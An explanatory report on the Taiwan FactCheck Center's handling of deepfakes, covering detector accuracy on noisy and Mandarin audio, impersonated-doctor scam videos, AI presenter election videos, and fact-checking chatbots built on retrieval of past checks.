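*Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collected 254 hours of real and fake speech from four media platforms and found that detectors which did well on public datasets did much worse on material from elsewhere. Retraining detectors with recordings from the platforms and artificially altered copies of other recordings lowered the average equal error rate to 3.54 percent. This is the error rate when a detector is adjusted to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags among real recordings, and guessing would give 50 percent. Retraining therefore seems to fix much of the problem with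 social-media audio, at least for platforms that the developers have sampled.

Repeated forwarding probably doesn't explain the failure on the Lai video, because YouTube removed the video before it had spread widely. Forwarding would also tend to damage the sound along with the picture, and the sound was clean. The forger may have started from a bad copy or made the picture worse on purpose. Hsu said at the workshop that some forgers deliberately lower a video's quality to defeat detectors, though he did not say that this happened with the Lai video.

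Some clues remain visible even in poor-quality video. Hsu told Chen Po-hua that a real speaker's mouth visibly closes, while a forged mouth tends to blur or never quite shut. This helps identify altered lips like Yu's, but it would not have helped with Lai, whose mouth was real and closed at the wrong moments.

A recording's length could also affect the result. The open-source audio detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* accept only four seconds at a time, so the researchers cut each recording into pieces. The Lai video would give six full pieces and the Ko recording fourteen, so one bad piece would count for more in the Lai video. This inference is based on the number of pieces, not on a measured effect.

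Other features of a recording have larger measured effects. Chandra and colleagues retrained their open-source audio detectors on part of the collection, then examined the errors on 2,000 four-second clips from the rest. Accuracy was 7.66 percent lower on clips with background noise, 17.94 percent lower on clips with music, and 35.39 percent lower on silent clips. The detectors also missed many more fakes when there was music, which is a problem because forgers commonly add it.

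### What tests on Mandarin have found

In the same analysis, accuracy was 7.21 percent lower on average for languages other than English, a smaller drop than the one for music. This figure combines all the other languages in a collection that is 78.7 percent English, so it doesn't show how accurate detectors are on Mandarin. The best commercial audio detector reached 89 percent accuracy over the whole collection and caught 84 percent of the fakes. Even these results may be too high, because when the staff could not trace an audio-only item, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

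An older experiment separates language from other causes better. *The Codecfake Dataset and Countermeasures for the Universally Detection of Deepfake Audio* (2024) used fakes made from one collection of English speech and one of Chinese. A detector trained and tested on English had an equal error rate of 0.205 percent. When the researchers tested it on Chinese, the rate rose by 3.669 points, to about 3.9 percent. The reverse switch, from Chinese training to English testing, cost 1.536 points. Training on both languages gave the best result, 0.177 percent. (The two collections have different speakers and probably different recording conditions, so some of the gap may not be due to language.)

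An error rate of 3.9 percent would still be excellent on social media. *VoiceWukong* (2024) tested 12 open-source detectors under harder conditions, and most had error rates of around 25 percent even in English. Most did worse in Chinese, which the researchers attributed to the detectors being trained on English data.

But detectors don't always find Chinese harder than English. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) lists error figures by language for 11 detectors. Six did worse on Chinese than on English, some only slightly. The other five did better, and all five build on large speech models, which learn from a great deal of recorded speech before they are trained to find fakes. One, based on a model called Wav2Vec, had an error figure of 18.6 for Chinese and 40.1 for English.

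Later benchmarks mostly test detectors on less familiar material. *XMAD-Bench* (2025) has 668.8 hours of speech in seven languages, including Mandarin, and is designed to test detectors on speakers and generators that were not in their training data. It argues that the scores above 99 percent on older tests don't reflect how detectors perform in practice. *BabelFake* (2026) compared detectors of fake talking videos in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish, and found no language consistently harder than the others. This is weak evidence about Mandarin, which is much less like English than the other four languages are.

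A detector trained on speech from mainland China might also have trouble with Taiwanese speakers, who pronounce some sounds differently. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) treats Taiwanese Mandarin as a separate category and also tests recordings after the kind of processing media files go through. But Taiwanese Mandarin makes up only 5.04 percent of the test set, compared with 22.13 percent for other Mandarin. Most of the Taiwanese recordings are genuine, so a detector that labeled every recording real would look accurate on them.

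Together, the tests suggest that detectors trained mainly on English are somewhat less accurate on Mandarin, but that unfamiliar fakes and messy recordings usually reduce accuracy more. For the Lai video, the real footage is a more likely cause of the tool's difficulty than the language. Both may have contributed, but the center's account doesn't give enough detail to tell.

### The deepfaked doctors

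By 2026, many of the fake speaking videos the center examined were advertisements. Chen (2026) reported in *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* that scammers were using television interviews, speeches and radio recordings to clone the faces and voices of well-known Taiwanese doctors, who then appeared to recommend eye drops, lozenges and supplements. The article cites no detector score for any of the videos.

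The center's reporter asked the doctors. Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist, said patients kept bringing the products to his clinic. Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, had put up a notice outside his clinic reading "I do not sell medicine." These denials are more convincing than a politician's because the doctors' hospitals support them and the products can be traced to someone else. Reporters looked up three shopping sites that sold the same product under Lu's name. Each site's web address was registered for only one year, with the owner's identity hidden. Two sites listed locations in the Chinese provinces of Shanxi and Fujian, and the third listed Arizona.

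Fact-checkers can't verify a video by calling the doctor in it if the doctor is invented. In late 2025 the center exposed a "Dr. Chen" whose YouTube videos claimed, among other things, that a Taipei hospital had developed a bacterial therapy that could cure diabetes in three months. According to the Taipei Times, experts from Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security helped the center conclude that AI had probably made the videos. The stethoscope didn't look real, and two different faces appeared under the same name. The center also checked the medical claims against published studies and asked other doctors about them, which was arguably more important because a real doctor could have made the same false claims.

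In June 2026 the center and the institute analyzed 74 YouTube channels that regularly posted videos of AI-made doctors. Nearly two-thirds had names made from the same few words, such as "health" and "retirement". Some had Chinese names but permanent addresses containing Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words, which suggests that somebody had created them in bulk for other countries. Fifteen switched overnight from health advice to subjects such as subsidies and wars. These patterns are good evidence of mass production, and that evidence doesn't weaken as synthetic voices improve. They don't prove that a particular video is synthetic, because a real doctor could hire a company that uses templates.

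## Generative AI, transcription and the center's view of AI

It takes much less time to make a fake video than to check one. In February 2024 Li reported that the center had tested AI software available online and found that users could make a good-quality film in under thirty minutes. The center spent five hours checking the army-disinfectant rumor in 2021, which was fast for a check. Li didn't name the software or describe the film, so the test is only a rough guide to how long making a fake takes.

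Li's article was partly about election videos in which an AI-generated presenter read out a script. In one video, the presenter repeated a rumor, about ten years old, that Lai Ching-te had children with mistresses. In others, presenters read from a document full of baseless stories about Tsai Ing-wen, then the president. Ready-made software is well suited to such videos because they don't require imitating a real person's face or voice. The video about Lai wasn't very convincing, and Li pointed to the narrator's lips and the blurred objects in the background as obvious signs of AI. But the center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it, and 98 of them had published their first posts within the same four months of 2022. Whoever ran those accounts probably cared more about having something to post than about its quality.

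The center has also tried a chatbot from Cofacts, the independent rumor database. The chatbot uses generative AI to point out what looks suspicious in a message and suggest ways for readers to check it, mainly when nobody has answered the message yet. According to 何 (2024), in *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人*, a reporter from the center sent it a claim that Russia had sunk a NATO troop ship and killed more than 7,000 soldiers. Cofacts had no answer on file, but the AI analysis gave reasons to doubt the message's source, content and wording.

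That was a sensible reply, but a chatbot that cast doubt on every message would also have passed this test. To rule that out, the reporter would have had to send some true messages that sound just as dramatic, such as the April 2022 news that Russia had lost the flagship of its Black Sea Fleet. Cofacts can tolerate some unnecessary doubt because it wants its users to be skeptical, but a fact-checker deciding on a verdict can't.

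### The shared chatbot

In June 2024 Cristina Tardáguila, founder of the Brazilian fact-checking group Lupa and a former deputy director of the IFCN, asked the world's fact-checkers at their annual summit in Sarajevo to build a "super chatbot" together. She argued that fact-checkers had good data which others might misuse. She said a chatbot that pooled fact-checks already existed, but its operators had a Russian background. By the end of August at least 46 organizations had said they were willing to take part, and 何 counted the center among nearly 50 supporters.

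An ordinary chatbot can answer a question from patterns it learned in training, without consulting any document. If it learned little about the subject, it may still produce a fluent answer, parts of which may be invented. The shared chatbot is supposed to find relevant fact-checks first and base its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

A reader in Taiwan might ask about the video of the bird in the bamboo hat, and the collection might include a Turkish check of it. According to the Nigerian fact-checking outlet RoundCheck, a language model first rewrites the question to account for its context, place and date. The software then searches the collection for checks of the same claim, and a language model uses the results to write a reply in the reader's language. Fact Crescendo's *Global Fact‑Check Chatbot* (2025) adds that a "planner-evaluator" model double-checks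 the sources before the chatbot responds.

This reduces invented answers because the model has a relevant text to summarize, and a link to that text lets the reader check the summary against it. But the search may find the wrong check, such as the old one about Kaohsiung's water when the reader asked about Taichung's. The model may also misstate the right check, such as by turning "unproven" into "false". If nobody has checked the claim, the chatbot should say so, but the model may answer from its training instead. The evaluator can catch some of these errors, but it is also AI and can make mistakes. An accurate summary will still be wrong if the original check was wrong or is out of date, and RoundCheck makes a similar point about flawed databases.

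何 was more optimistic about Fátima 3.0, a similar chatbot from the Brazilian group Aos Fatos, and said that it avoids invented answers because its language model was trained only on Aos Fatos's own articles. That is probably not quite right, because Fátima correctly answered a Chinese question about whether Kamala Harris is American, replying in Portuguese, and a model trained only on one Brazilian group's articles could hardly do that. More likely, Aos Fatos took a general model and told it to answer from the articles. Such a model can still draw on the rest of its training, so its answers can stray from the articles. Aos Fatos tested Fátima for more than eight months before opening it fully, and set up ways to monitor its answers.

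The shared project became the Global Fact-Check Chatbot, which 60 organizations presented in Rio de Janeiro on 27 June 2025. Fact Crescendo, an Indian fact-checking group in the project, said the chatbot drew on more than 600,000 fact-checks from over 58 countries. In December the project was formally established with 38 founding members. The announcement, *The Global Fact-Check Chatbot (GFC) has been officially constituted* (2025), lists the center among them but gives no reason for the drop from 60 organizations in June. Some groups may have supported the idea without wanting to sign the collective agreement.

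According to the announcement, the chatbot is meant to help fact-checkers work faster and to serve the public in a way that might bring in money. Such income could matter a great deal to the center, whose contract with Meta was in doubt that same month.

The chatbot appears to be still running, as Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Fact-Check Bot*, a directory entry last updated in July 2026, lists it as active. The number of languages is less certain. RoundCheck reported ten at the start, *The internet is breaking* (Holan, 2025) gave more than 50, and the directory gives both "50+" and 31. None of these accounts reports an error rate or mentions a check by the center that relied on the chatbot. The chatbot would be most useful to the center for finding foreign checks of videos like the one of the bird, which its reporters otherwise have to look for themselves. It would help much less with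 a new rumor that exists only in Taiwan.

The center does not appear to have a generative chatbot of its own. Its LINE chatbot sends automatic replies, according to *Taiwan FactCheck Foundation*, a page on the charity-giving site Benevity. The center also promoted a chatbot from the Philippine fact-checking group VeraFiles to Filipinos living in Taiwan. About 100 had joined by the time Summer Chen described the work to Meedan.

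### Transcripts and other language work

Poynter (2024) reported that Nikita Roy, a fellow of the International Center for Journalists, told fact-checkers at the Sarajevo summit to use generative AI for "language tasks", such as drafting headlines or translating stories. She advised them not to use it for "knowledge tasks", in which the answer comes from the model's training data.

The center's AI policy lists transcripts among its current uses of AI, and producing them is a language task in Roy's sense. Topic research, which the policy also lists, may or may not be one, depending on the question. A reporter who asks a model which agencies publish reservoir data can then read the data, but one who asks whether the reservoir is polluted is relying on the model's training.

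The best-known Taiwanese remark about AI transcripts saving time comes from Charles Yeh, the founder of MyGoPen, not from the center. Chan (2024) reports in the Guardian article *From beef noodles to bots* that Yeh said transcripts make checking video and audio more efficient. Yeh added that MyGoPen sometimes uses AI for comparison, identification and translation, but people still do the verification.

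His point about transcripts probably applies to the Taiwan FactCheck Center too, since searching a transcript for a phrase is much quicker than listening to a long interview. But if transcription software missed a "not" in Lai's genuine interview about the opposition alliance, the transcript would seem to confirm the fake. The center requires at least three people to review each report, but they would catch this error only if one of them listened to the recording.

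### What the staff have said about AI

In 2020 Summer Chen, then editor in chief of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, asked whether AI could combat fake news if it could also generate it. The center's article announcing Rumor Catcher quotes her question and her statement that AI tools "dramatically increase the speed, reach, and impact" of fact-checking in Taiwan. The trial had only recently begun, and the article gives no before-and-after figures. Rumor Catcher was only a partial answer to her question, because it groups rumors the same way whether a person or a machine wrote them.

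Three years later the center's staff were talking more about the difficulties AI caused. Chen Wei-ting (陳偉婷), its deputy chief editor, spoke at a workshop on 29 and 30 July 2023, the dates given in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *TFC workshop discusses challenges brought by AI* (2023). She said that AI-made pictures had appeared in large numbers since late 2022 and were getting harder to recognize, which made fact-checking more difficult. One set that spread around the Lunar New Year seemed to show ice flowers on the Songhua River in China. Another picture, of an explosion near the Pentagon, briefly pushed down American share prices even though it had visible flaws, such as a street lamp without a base.

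Chen Wei-ting then showed 30 participants more than ten photos and videos and asked which were real. 陳 and 吳 report in *【實作分流課程1】 明察秋毫不疑處有疑 AI時代的媒體識讀術* that the participants disagreed about every item. They were there to learn, so their answers are weak evidence of how professionals would do. Chen did see benefits to AI images, but in entertainment and education rather than in fact-checking.

Chiu Chia-yi (Eve Chiu in English), the center's chief executive, called AI's development "unstoppable" in Chan's article of June 2024. She said deepfakes with AI-generated celebrity voices had been widespread during that January's elections. According to Li, the center had seen fewer fakes made with AI than with traditional editing until mid-December 2023, but several new AI videos appeared in the last month before the vote.

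At the July 2024 workshop, the center's deputy editor, Chen Pei-huang (陳培煌), said fact-checkers should neither completely trust nor completely distrust AI tools. He argued that a first pass with a tool can shorten a check and leave more time to look for the decisive evidence. In the center's report on the workshop, he also called the tools' ambiguous answers a major challenge.

Tsai Tung-chan (蔡東棧), an editor in the center's education department, called AI a double-edged sword at a volunteer training session in Taichung on 30 June (his account doesn't give the year). He said it speeds up tedious work and gives people more time to innovate, but also gives bad actors an opportunity. Tsai was talking about AI in general, so his remark isn't evidence that AI has saved the center time.

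Guests at the center's events have often been more specific about the benefits, but about other organizations' tools. At a forum in 2023, Pablo Fernandez of the Argentine group Chequeado said automating repetitive tasks had given his staff more time for intricate work. The moderator, computer scientist Wang Ming-Hung, advised organizations to find the main problems in their daily work before choosing any AI, according to the center's article on the forum.

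Summer Chen returned to the subject in May 2026 in her essay *事實查核工作如何面對 AI時代的資訊操弄*. She had led the center's editorial team from 2019 to 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Summer Chen*, and then co-founded FactLink. She wrote that AI had amplified information manipulation and sped up the fight against it. She compared her earlier work to that of ground troops, who put all their effort into one rumor at a time. She now thinks journalists also have to ask who benefits from a campaign and learn how it operates. She still wants them to use AI, data analysis and cybersecurity research, but her essay is much less hopeful than her comments in 2020.

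### Whether AI saves the staff time

Chen Pei-huang's claim that a first pass saves time is plausible even if the tools often fail, because they are quick to run. Suppose a test takes ten minutes and a clear, correct result saves an hour. The reporter comes out ahead if that happens more than once in six tests. But suppose one test in ten also gives a misleading result that wastes two hours. The tool then has to help more than one time in three. (These figures are invented, and the center has not published real ones.)

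An hour is probably too high an estimate of the time saved on many of the center's checks. For the fake video of Lai praising the alliance, even a clear answer from the tool would have saved little time, because the reporter still needed the original interview to show what Lai had said.

Chen's essay describes two election-night checks in which a detector would probably have helped even less. In 2020 a video seemed to show an official calling out a vote for candidate number 2 while a colleague marked it for number 3. The center's staff worked out within 15 minutes that the sound came from the legislative count, while the camera was pointing at the presidential count. In 2024 another video seemed to show ballots hidden in the bottom of a ballot box. That night the staff couldn't establish where the video came from, and the youngest fact-checker voted against publishing. They later found the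 polling station by following clues that it was in an elementary school, possibly in Pingtung County in southern Taiwan.

A first pass is more useful when there is no original to find, as with the bird in the hat, but the reporter still looked for other evidence in that case.

AI can also save time on each check while increasing the total amount of work. Chen Wei-ting was talking about harder checks and Chen Pei-huang about a quicker first step, so both can be right. If AI cut an eight-hour check to seven hours but gave the center 20 percent more checks, the staff would have about 5 percent more work.
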